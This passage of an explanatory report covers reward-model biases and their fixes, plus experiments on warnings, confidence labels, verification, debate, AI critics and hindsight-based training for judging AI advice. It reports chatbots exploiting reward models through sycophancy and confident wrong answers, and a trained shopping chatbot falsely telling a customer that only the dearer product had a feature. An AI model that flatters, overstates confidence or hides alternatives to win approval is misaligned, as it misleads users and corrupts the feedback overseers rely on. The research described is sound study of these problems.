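Bharadwaj and colleagues tried adding training examples as a remedy. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the winning answer.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
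| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The remedy increased disagreement over sycophancy and structure because the reward models had not rewarded these features more than people did. Training the models to score lists lower took their scores further from the judgements of people, who often preferred a list.

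The target throughout was agreement with people. If people overrate a confident wrong answer, a reward model that matches their ratings perfectly will overrate it too.

Other methods try to separate quality from style inside the reward model. ODIN, described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), produces one score for quality and another for length, and developers discard the length score before training the chatbot. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from features that shouldn't. On mathematics problems, its reward model's average reward hardly varied with answer length. The ordinary reward models in that test gave *lower* scores to longer answers, so a standard penalty for length would have increased their bias.

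Sycophancy is harder to separate from quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found it in all five reward models it tested, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. Inside these models, the signal for agreement with the user overlaps with the signal for a good answer, so removing the first by simple subtraction damages the second.

The most promising recent method makes the reward easier to inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from named criteria, each with its own weight. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices of Gemma, a Google model told to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. That constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy came out positive. This preference could easily have gone unnoticed in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see it and replace it with a penalty.

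They then asked models to assess the same piece of writing after the user said he or she liked or disliked it. With the penalty, all three models' assessments depended less on the user's opinion, even for kinds of writing left out of training. The test is useful because it measures what the chatbot does, not only how the reward model scores a fixed set of answers. But developers can change the weight of a criterion only if they have thought to name it.

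Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In the earlier example, a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers. Suppose the score has weights of 0.5 on quality, 0.5 on length and 0.3 on confidence, and the three are unrelated. The table shows the average gain in standard deviations.

| | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | +1.15 | +1.15 | +0.69 |
| Score without length | +1.51 | 0 | +0.91 |

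Removing the effect of length from scores strengthens selection for quality, as the developer intended, but it also strengthens selection for confident answers. If confident answers tend to be less accurate, this will cancel some of the gain in quality.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar effect in a small Llama model. They trained it with a reward model and subtracted points for each extra token. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training with the same reward model but no penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. This may be because caveats and reasoning make answers longer, so the penalty trains the model to leave them out.

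People follow confident advisers more closely when they can't see the advisers' errors, so a short, confident wrong answer may mislead readers more than a long, cautious one.

The usual tests can't show whether a correction worked. Developers normally check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers written before the correction, but the chatbot then writes new answers that exploit whatever the reward model still overrates. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on the fixed set can look the same whether a correction succeeded, shifted the bias or lowered the true quality of the answers. They reviewed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

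### When detail is part of the quality

Length and formatting are relatively easy to correct for because a computer can count them and an editor can often change them without changing the advice. Style control can still remove too much. In an example from LMSYS, explaining the reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better, so the weight on length will include some of the value of the explanation.

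Suppose that, for the model that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, 0.3 of the 0.5 attributed to style really came from useful explanation. The analyst should then subtract only 0.2, which gives an adjusted win rate of 55 per cent instead of 48. The model would then be better than its rival, but the analyst can't tell from the votes whether 0.2 or 0.5 is the right amount to subtract.

A randomised experiment could measure the effect of formatting by showing some people an answer with headings and others the same answer without them. Specificity is harder to separate from quality, because removing the date and customer forecast from the price-cut plan would also make it harder to carry out and check. An analyst could count the numbers, dates and names in each answer and add the counts to the formula, but the formula would then subtract as much for a correct number as for an invented one.

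To separate the value of detail from its appeal, researchers need some answers with correct details and some with incorrect details, labeled accordingly. Suppose someone asks how many customers the software firm would need after the price cut to earn the same profit as now, and the correct answer is 2,000. Researchers could use a reward model to compare that answer with a vague one ("many more than now"), and the vague one with a specific wrong answer (1,300).

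| What the reward model favours | 2,000 or "many more"? | "Many more" or 1,300? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific answers | Chooses 2,000 | Chooses 1,300 |
| Vague answers | Chooses "many more" | Chooses "many more" |
| Accurate answers | Chooses 2,000 | Chooses "many more" |

A biased reward model could do well on either comparison alone, but only a model that favours accuracy gets both right. Developers could also train on such sets of three, which would train the reward model to score a correct detail above no detail, and no detail above a wrong one.

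Arena has begun to collect labels of this kind on a large scale. In July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with checks of factual claims. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual part of the comparison. This part counts for 25 per cent by default. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose the factual part, though it may well lose the vote.

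The agents have checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Arena found only a weak positive relationship between models' scores from voters and their scores for factual accuracy. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points when accuracy counted for more. This doesn't prove that they won votes by misleading people, because the leaders on one measure usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it.

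Unlike style control, this method doesn't penalise a long or detailed answer if its claims are true. But because it averages over claims, a model could reduce the penalty for a serious error by adding true claims that are easy to make. One false claim lowers the average to 50 per cent in an answer with two claims, but only to 90 per cent in an answer with ten.

Arena checks only objective claims that the agents can verify on the web. In the price-cut plan, they might be able to check a claim about competitors' prices, but not the forecast of 300 new customers by June or whether the firm should cut its price at all. Training a reward model on these labels could lead it to score true facts above invented ones, but its score for the forecast would still depend on how convincing people had found similar forecasts.

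## What helps a person judge AI advice better?

Training AI models is unlikely to remove every convincing wrong answer, so researchers have also tried to help readers judge AI answers. They have added warnings and confidence labels, offered ways to check answers, paid readers to be accurate, told them the right answers afterwards, and had a second AI argue the other side.

To improve people's judgment, a remedy has to lower their acceptance of wrong advice by more than it lowers their acceptance of right advice. A fall in acceptance of wrong advice isn't enough by itself, because someone who rejected everything would accept no wrong advice. In the example of the 200 answers, judges approved 60 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If a remedy cut both figures by 20 points, judges would approve only 10 per cent of the wrong answers, but they would be no better at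 telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Three remedies on the same questions

Many studies can't apply this test because they use only wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) gave 400 people a mix of good and bad advice. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars from photographs. They answered alone, read advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, and then answered again.

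One group saw the ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlights on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group got the reasoning without the conclusion, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

Bo and colleagues looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and calculated

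appropriate reliance ratio = share who followed good advice / share who followed bad advice

A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. But the ratio can rise even if people get no better at telling the two apart. If 60 per cent of people follow good advice and 30 per cent follow bad advice, the ratio is 2. If both shares fall by 20 points, the ratio is 4. Looking at the two shares separately is therefore safer.

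On the logic questions, with the disclaimer, people followed bad advice less and good advice more, and the ratio rose significantly. The highlights and the missing conclusion also made people follow bad advice less, but seemed to make them follow good advice less too. On the bean counts, no remedy improved the ratio.

The disclaimer's success is a little surprising, because the same sentence appeared under good and bad advice and so contained no information about which was which. The disclaimer may have made people read more carefully, or the result may have been due to chance. Testing three remedies on two tasks gave six comparisons, and if no remedy had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26 per cent. Bo and colleagues also warn that people who see a disclaimer every day may learn to ignore it.

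Participants got 36 per cent of the logic questions right on their own and 46 per cent after reading the advice. They would have got 62 per cent if they had given the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it. None of the remedies significantly changed the final scores.

### Warnings

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning modelled on the one ChatGPT displayed at the time. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 questions: a correct one, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. For example, the correct answer to a question about the colour of the Sun from space was white. The minor fabrication was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

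Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a scale from 1 to 5. With every answer, about half also saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Type of answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of the fabricated answers and left ratings of the correct ones almost unchanged, so the gap between correct answers and minor fabrications grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points.

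However, the fabricated answers contained clues. Even the minor fabrication about the Sun began with "Surprisingly". A warning can prompt people to look for such clues, but it will help less when wrong advice reads like right advice, as the plan for the price cut did.

The warning also made people click "dislike" more often, but had no significant effect on "likes". A developer who trained a model only on likes would therefore benefit little from readers being more careful.

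Warnings can also go unnoticed. In a German experiment, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot gave correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown. The disclaimer didn't significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. More than half of the participants failed a memory test on what they had read about the data sources. Because the information was correct, reduced trust would have been a bad result, and the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have protected anyone from bad advice.

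### Confidence labels

Unlike a warning on every answer, a confidence label could show people which answers to doubt, provided that the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

In the *When Should I Trust This?* experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or to start the drug at five times the usual dose. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage, which the researchers set regardless of whether the answer was right.

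On a five-point scale, people rated answers labeled high-confidence 3.77 for accuracy and answers labeled low-confidence 3.62. Among the same participants, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers detected no difference between the label's effects on right and wrong answers, which makes this another case in which a cue raised ratings of both by about the same amount.

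Labels would help more if they were accurate. Suppose that a label is correct with probability q, so that right answers get a high-confidence label with probability q and wrong answers get one with probability 1 − q. If the effects of correctness and the label simply add together, the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers will be

0.155 + 0.15 × (2q − 1)

The first number is the gap due to correctness and the second is the effect of the label. When q is 0.5, the labels are uninformative and the gap is 0.155. It rises to 0.245 when 80 per cent of labels are correct and to 0.305 when all of them are. If every label were wrong, the gap would almost disappear. Perfect labels could roughly double people's discernment on this task, but would still leave right and wrong answers less than a third of a point apart.

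One reason may be that people interpret confidence labels differently. The researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from a source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, and so saw no need to check it again. A high-confidence label on a wrong answer is especially harmful to such a user because it discourages them from checking.

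Labels can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, beside a Wikipedia passage with the facts. When the researchers coloured each phrase from red to green according to how well it matched the passage, participants found the answer easier to check and trusted the AI more.

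Placing more trust in an AI that has given a half-wrong answer may be reasonable here, because the colours showed people which half to ignore. The experiment used only this answer, and it measured trust, not whether people could tell the true claims from the false ones. The colouring also requires a reliable source to compare the answer with.

### Checking

A confidence label is only as reliable as the system that produced it. People can avoid relying on the label by checking the answer elsewhere, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, clickable sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Only 39 of the 1,000 American AI users surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* said they never check answers. But participants in the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues opened a citation for just under a tenth of the answers that had one.

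*Chat but Verify*, the Penn State study that found people more trusting of a conversational chatbot, also tested whether a button would encourage them to check its answers. Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health question of a chatbot that gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

The researchers assigned each person to one of four versions of the chatbot. The first had no means of checking information, and the second had only a small warning icon. The third had a button people could click to verify the information, and the fourth made them click it before going on. McVerry reports that nearly half of participants verified the information when they had the option. Only people who clicked a button trusted the chatbot less, and the icon alone did not reduce trust.

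As in the citation experiment, people in the optional group chose whether to check, so those who clicked may already have been more sceptical. The fairest comparison is between everyone who had to click and everyone who had no button, because people were assigned to those groups at random.

The experiment also included no correct advice, so it can't show whether checking helps people tell right advice from wrong or makes them doubt all advice. In principle, checking should be better than a general warning, because a good source will support right advice and contradict wrong advice.

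The source people check AI advice against also matters. In the experiment on warm and neutral chatbots, people who consulted other AI tools tended to get more questions right, but people who searched the web did not. But participants chose their own sources, so the more capable ones may have preferred AI tools. Questioning the same model again seems less promising, since when BCG consultants raised doubts, GPT-4 mostly gave more arguments for its original conclusion.

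### Paying people to be accurate

People might judge advice more carefully if mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, in three of their five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total. Participants were asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the small model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

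In the experiments with payments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". The table shows the results of one experiment with 843 people, in which those with access to AI could choose whether to ask for its advice. The share of wrong answers is 100 per cent minus the sum of the other two columns.

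| Group | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers and more than halved the share of right answers. Some people must have given up right answers they would have reached on their own. In another of the experiments, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

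Payment helped a little. When money was at stake, people with access to AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and they gave more right answers. Saying "I don't know" lost nothing, so answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. But the paid group with AI got 16 per cent right and 76 per cent wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the six. The paid group without AI lost about 3 cents in all.

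The design makes the harm from AI easy to see, because relying on bad advice can't be a sensible way to save effort. But it also makes any reduction in reliance look like an improvement. If the AI had usually been right, asking it less often would have lowered people's scores. The experiments therefore show that payment makes people more cautious, but not that it makes them better judges. The stakes were also tiny, and a business owner with thousands of dollars at risk may take more care.

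### Feedback

Jones and colleagues found that people learned which AI adviser to trust only if they saw the right answers. However, the percentages they reported are less encouraging about feedback than this finding suggests.

The table shows the percentage of participants who gave up a right answer for the adviser's wrong one on the fifth and last question. Every adviser argued for a wrong answer on that question, whatever its record on the first four. The researchers had picked a question that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent.

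| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

Feedback made people less likely to be misled by the adviser with a bad record, but more likely to be misled when the adviser with a good record made a mistake, because they had learned whom to trust without learning how to recognise a bad answer.

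It usually makes sense to trust an adviser with a good record. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, extra trust in it will help far more often than it hurts. Trust becomes riskier when the questions change. A business owner may come to trust a chatbot because it keeps getting tax rules right, and then get bad advice from it about entering a new market.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants again got feedback, and on the last question the adviser argued for either a right or a wrong answer.

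| Adviser | Persuaded people of a right answer | Persuaded people of a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the subject, and they often had to defend an answer they had not chosen. They were less persuasive than the AI overall, and the gap was larger when they were wrong than when they were right. This suggests that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they listened to a human, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

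Jones and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that an AI should give its answer without trying to persuade anyone. They gave some participants a single sentence stating the AI's answer and let others discuss the question with the AI. The figures below are for the first four questions, when participants disagreed with the AI and got no feedback.

| Form of advice | Accepted the AI's right answer | Accepted the AI's wrong answer |
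|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

Conversation made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, but the increase was much larger for right answers. An AI defending a wrong answer in conversation sometimes struggled to keep its argument coherent, which may have helped people notice the answer was wrong. Explanations did better here than in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, perhaps because people could ask questions instead of only reading. Still, almost half of those who heard an argument for a wrong answer accepted it. The participants were mostly psychology students answering reasoning puzzles, and an argument about business strategy may have fewer flaws that people can spot.

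### Debate between models

An opponent who looks for weaknesses in an argument might expose more of them than a conversation would. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The model arguing against the price cut could point out that each new customer costs $30 a month to serve. Once this was mentioned, the owner could easily check it rather than take it on trust.

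Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about science and technology topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between two statements and rated their confidence. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. Each debater wrote one short argument in each of three rounds, without seeing the other's argument for that round.

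For comparison, other judges talked to a single AI adviser that defended one of the two statements, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. They could ask it questions, much as people do with an ordinary chatbot. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar comparison, using claims about COVID-19 and judges who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus.

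| Experiment | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In both experiments, judges did better after a debate and no better after talking to one adviser. The result for the single adviser also fits the standard used for the other remedies. If the adviser defends the right statement half the time, then

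share of judges who are right = ½ × (right advice accepted) + ½ × (1 − wrong advice accepted)

If 48.8 per cent of judges were right, people must have accepted the adviser's claims about as often when they were false as when they were true. In the COVID-19 experiment, the same calculation gives a gap of 20 percentage points between the acceptance rates for true and false claims.

The gain from debate in the newer experiment may be smaller than it looks. The judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The published percentages fit a group of 92 judges, and a group that small could also reach the final score of 57.6 per cent by guessing. Two other groups who read the same kind of debate improved by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant. Together with the COVID-19 result, these gains are reasonable evidence that debate helps somewhat.

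Earlier research suggests that debate helps judges most when the debaters can quote evidence. Michael and colleagues (2023), cited by Carro and colleagues, found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. When debaters and judges had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Debaters discussing a business strategy have no text that contains the answer, but they could quote the firm's accounts or market data.

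The comparison with a single adviser is also artificial in one respect, because the researchers made that adviser wrong half the time. People who simply follow a real chatbot that answers 90 per cent of such questions correctly will be right 90 per cent of the time, far more often than the judges were after either debate. Debate is more useful when a chatbot's reliability is low or unknown, as it usually is for strategic advice.

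Combining several opinions may help further. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups of judges, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debates and 65.3 per cent after. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing, so partners in a firm could reasonably write down their verdicts separately before they talk. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the whole group.

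### AI critics and false alarms

An AI critic looks for faults in an answer but, unlike a debater, doesn't have to defend another one. A good critic raises few objections to a good answer, whereas in a debate one side always attacks the right answer. But a critic may report faults that don't exist.

Suppose that a critic objects to 80 per cent of wrong answers and that judges reject every answer it objects to. They judge the rest as they judged the plain versions of the 200 answers. The table compares two critics that differ only in how often they object to right answers.

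| Critic | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Objects to 20% of right answers | 48% | 6% | 42 points |
| Objects to 70% of right answers | 18% | 6% | 12 points |

Both critics cut the false positive rate from 30 to 6 per cent, so they would score equally in a study that counted only the errors they caught. But the second critic makes judges much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In this example, discernment falls below its original level if the critic objects to more than 40 per cent of right answers.

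Judges who can check objections will dismiss some of the false ones, but this is harder with strategic advice. A critic can object to almost any plan, good or bad, by saying that competitors may respond or customers may not come. An objection is more informative to the owner if it identifies a flaw that only a bad plan would have, such as a price that doesn't cover costs.

### Which remedies could help with strategic advice?

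None of the experiments on these remedies used strategic advice, and some of the remedies would be hard to apply to it. Paying people for accuracy or giving them feedback requires knowing the right answer, and a confidence label is hard to test if nobody can count how often the advice was right. A judge can use debate without knowing the right answer, but researchers need to know it to find out whether debate improved the judge's decision.

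| Remedy | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice | Tested on | Strategic advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with every answer | Fell | Hardly changed | General knowledge | No |
| Disclaimer asking people to verify | Fell | Rose | Logic questions; no clear benefit on estimates | No |
| High- or low-confidence label | Moved with the label | Moved with the label by about as much | Plant care, physics and drug doses | No |
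| Button for checking | Fell among people who clicked | Not tested | False health claims | No |
| Payment for accuracy | Fell slightly | Not tested | Details in films | No |
| Feedback on earlier answers | Fell for an AI with a bad record, rose for one with a good record | Not tested in the same experiment | Reasoning questions | No |
| Debate | Fell | Rose | Science, technology and COVID-19 | No |

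## Can plans be judged by their results?

The most direct way to judge plans is to carry them out and see which ones work.

### The cost of a direct trial

Suppose one chatbot's plans succeed 55 per cent of the time and another's 45 per cent. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to carry out roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

plans from each chatbot, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 390 plans from each chatbot, or 780 in all. If the success rates were 60 and 40 per cent, about 95 from each would be enough.

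The researchers who carried out research ideas from humans and AI spent an average of 103 hours on each. At that rate, 780 plans would take about 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work for one person. The Kenyan trial of an AI business assistant had 640 entrepreneurs and still detected no average effect. Such a trial also compares the average results of two sources of advice, so an owner can't use it to judge whether a particular plan is good.

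Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods. They simulate a plan's results, test judges on old cases, score the forecasts a plan contains, or grade the plan against explicit criteria.

### Ratings after a simulated result

In ordinary RLHF, people who rate advice have to imagine how it will turn out, and the advice can influence what they imagine. RLHS, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed, delays the rating until the judge has seen a simulated result. (The letters stand for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.) It has four steps:

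1. A customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A language model simulates the result of that decision. It doesn't need to see the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the result by making an option sound better than it is.
3. A judge compares two conversations, now knowing how each decision turned out, and chooses the better one.
4. Developers use these choices for ordinary preference training.

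The researchers tested this in their simulated shop and in two similar tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses. In each task, the customer had one essential requirement and a choice of three options. The customer's real benefit was 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it was

benefit = price of the cheapest suitable option / price paid

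Someone who paid $950 for a suitable dishwasher when another cost $770 would score 0.81.

The table shows the results for a small Llama model in the shop. Satisfaction and benefit are both scored from −1 to 1.

| When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
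| After a result simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied with advice that usually led them to buy the wrong product. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern. The last row suggests that the simulator doesn't have to be very good, at least in a task this simple.

The researchers also recruited 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

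| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots, although one led most buyers to a purchase they regretted.

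The method is harder to apply to strategy. In the shop, the simulator could look up whether a television had the right screen. To simulate the price cut, it would have to predict how many customers would join, which the owner doesn't know. At least its mistakes wouldn't depend on how persuasively the chatbot wrote. But if the simulator shared the fashionable preferences that researchers found in language models' strategic advice, training would reinforce them.

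The simulation also has to run long enough. If each month's profit counts for 95 per cent as much as the previous month's, the months after the first year carry 0.95¹² = 54 per cent of the total weight. A judge who saw only the first year could easily prefer a plan that did well at first and badly later. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer.

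Hindsight can also fail to penalize a chatbot for hiding the alternatives. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks. The $770 one had them too, but the customer learned only about the product they had bought, so they had no reason to complain. The researchers also tried showing the judge full information about every option, which is possible in a simulation.

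### Predicting results that are already known

Another approach is to test which judges can predict the results of experiments that have already been run. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of AI research ideas from conference papers. A pair might be two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the tests in the paper.

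They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers, and tested it on 1,585 newer pairs.

A model can do well on such a test by remembering the published answer, so the researchers took several precautions. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off. The search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date, and the researchers told the model that summarised the ideas to leave out any results. They also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished research projects.

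| Judge | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training | Full test set | 52% |
| Trained system | Full test set | 77% |
| Trained system | 45 on language technology | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | The same 45 | 48.9% |
| Trained system | 33 unpublished | 63.6% |

The experts were researchers judging topics in their own field, and as a group they did no better than chance. The gap between them and the system is only seven pairs out of 45, so its size is uncertain. The scoring was slightly stricter for the system, which had to give the same answer when the order of the two ideas was reversed.

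The unpublished pairs protect best against leaks, but they are also the smallest sample. Random guessing would get at least 21 of the 33 pairs right about 8 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the way ideas were presented affected the system's choices. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference, but the system slightly favoured longer descriptions. It was right 77.9 per cent of the time when the winning idea had the more detailed and technical description, compared with 70.6 per cent for the other pairs. It could still often pick the better idea when the other was described in more detail. Ideas that used complex mathematics but didn't work often misled the experts.

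*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, applies the approach to much smaller models, using public leaderboards as the source of results.

Business strategy offers few cases like these, because two firms that try different strategies also have different customers, staff and competitors, whereas two research methods can be run on the same test. The Nigerian business-plan competition had both plans and outcomes, but even machine learning predicted the outcomes poorly. Even if a system like this correctly picks the better of two plans, that plan may still lose money.

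### Scoring the forecasts in a plan

An owner with a single plan can check its predictions. The owner first lists the claims the plan depends on and turns each into a statement with a date and a clear test. For example, "Growth will more than pay for the cut" becomes "profit in June will be above $20,000". Before the firm acts, the plan's author gives each statement a probability, and the owner scores these probabilities against the results when the dates arrive.

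The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(f − o)²

where f is the probability and o is 1 if the statement came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

The table shows scores for two plans for the software firm's price cut. The confident plan describes the cut as certain to succeed, while the modest one describes it as an experiment that the firm will probably end in July.

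| Statement | Confident plan | Modest plan | Came true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of former trial users open the email by 31 March | 95% | 70% | Yes |
| At least 100 new customers join by 31 March | 95% | 70% | Yes |
| At least 300 new customers join by 30 June | 90% | 40% | No |
| Profit in June is above $20,000 | 90% | 10% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.41** | **0.09** | |

The two correct forecasts improve the confident plan's score a little, but the two wrong ones worsen it far more. The plan would have scored better if every forecast had been 50 per cent.

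An adviser can't expect to improve a Brier score by exaggerating. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f equals p. Saying 90 per cent when the true chance is 60 per cent raises the expected score from 0.24 to 0.33.

A single forecast is weak evidence of which adviser is better, however. In that example the event happens 60 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, the exaggerated forecast scores better than the honest one. Over ten independent forecasts of this kind, the adviser who exaggerates has only a 17 per cent chance of scoring better overall. Both advisers must also forecast the same statements, or one could score better by choosing easier ones.

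Forecasting tournaments show that this kind of scoring can work on a large scale. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals, using its own scoring system. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points. The scoring could therefore separate good forecasters from poor ones without anyone judging how convincing their reasoning sounded.

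The owner could therefore ask a forecasting system with a good record, rather than the plan's author, how likely the firm is to gain 300 new customers. This would check the plan before the firm spends any money. The system's input should include the facts about the firm but not the plan's arguments, which might bias the forecast.

Good forecasts still don't prove that a plan is good. If 300 customers did join by June and the owner scored only the first three statements, the confident plan would get an almost perfect 0.005 and the modest one 0.18. But profit would have fallen to $13,000, because the plan was wrong about money even though its customer forecasts were right.

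Even if a plan correctly forecasts profit after a price cut, we still don't know what profit would have been at the old price. If the plan claimed that a competitor would soon have taken half the firm's customers at the old price, nobody could check that claim once the firm had cut its price. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but lists forecasts of the form "if X happens, what follows?" among the remaining challenges. The cautious chatbot's suggestion to try the cut on a few customers would help. If the firm chose those customers at random, it could compare them with the rest and see the results of both prices at once.

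### Grading plans against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each. A language model can score a plan against a rubric in seconds, so developers can use the scores to train models long before any results arrive.

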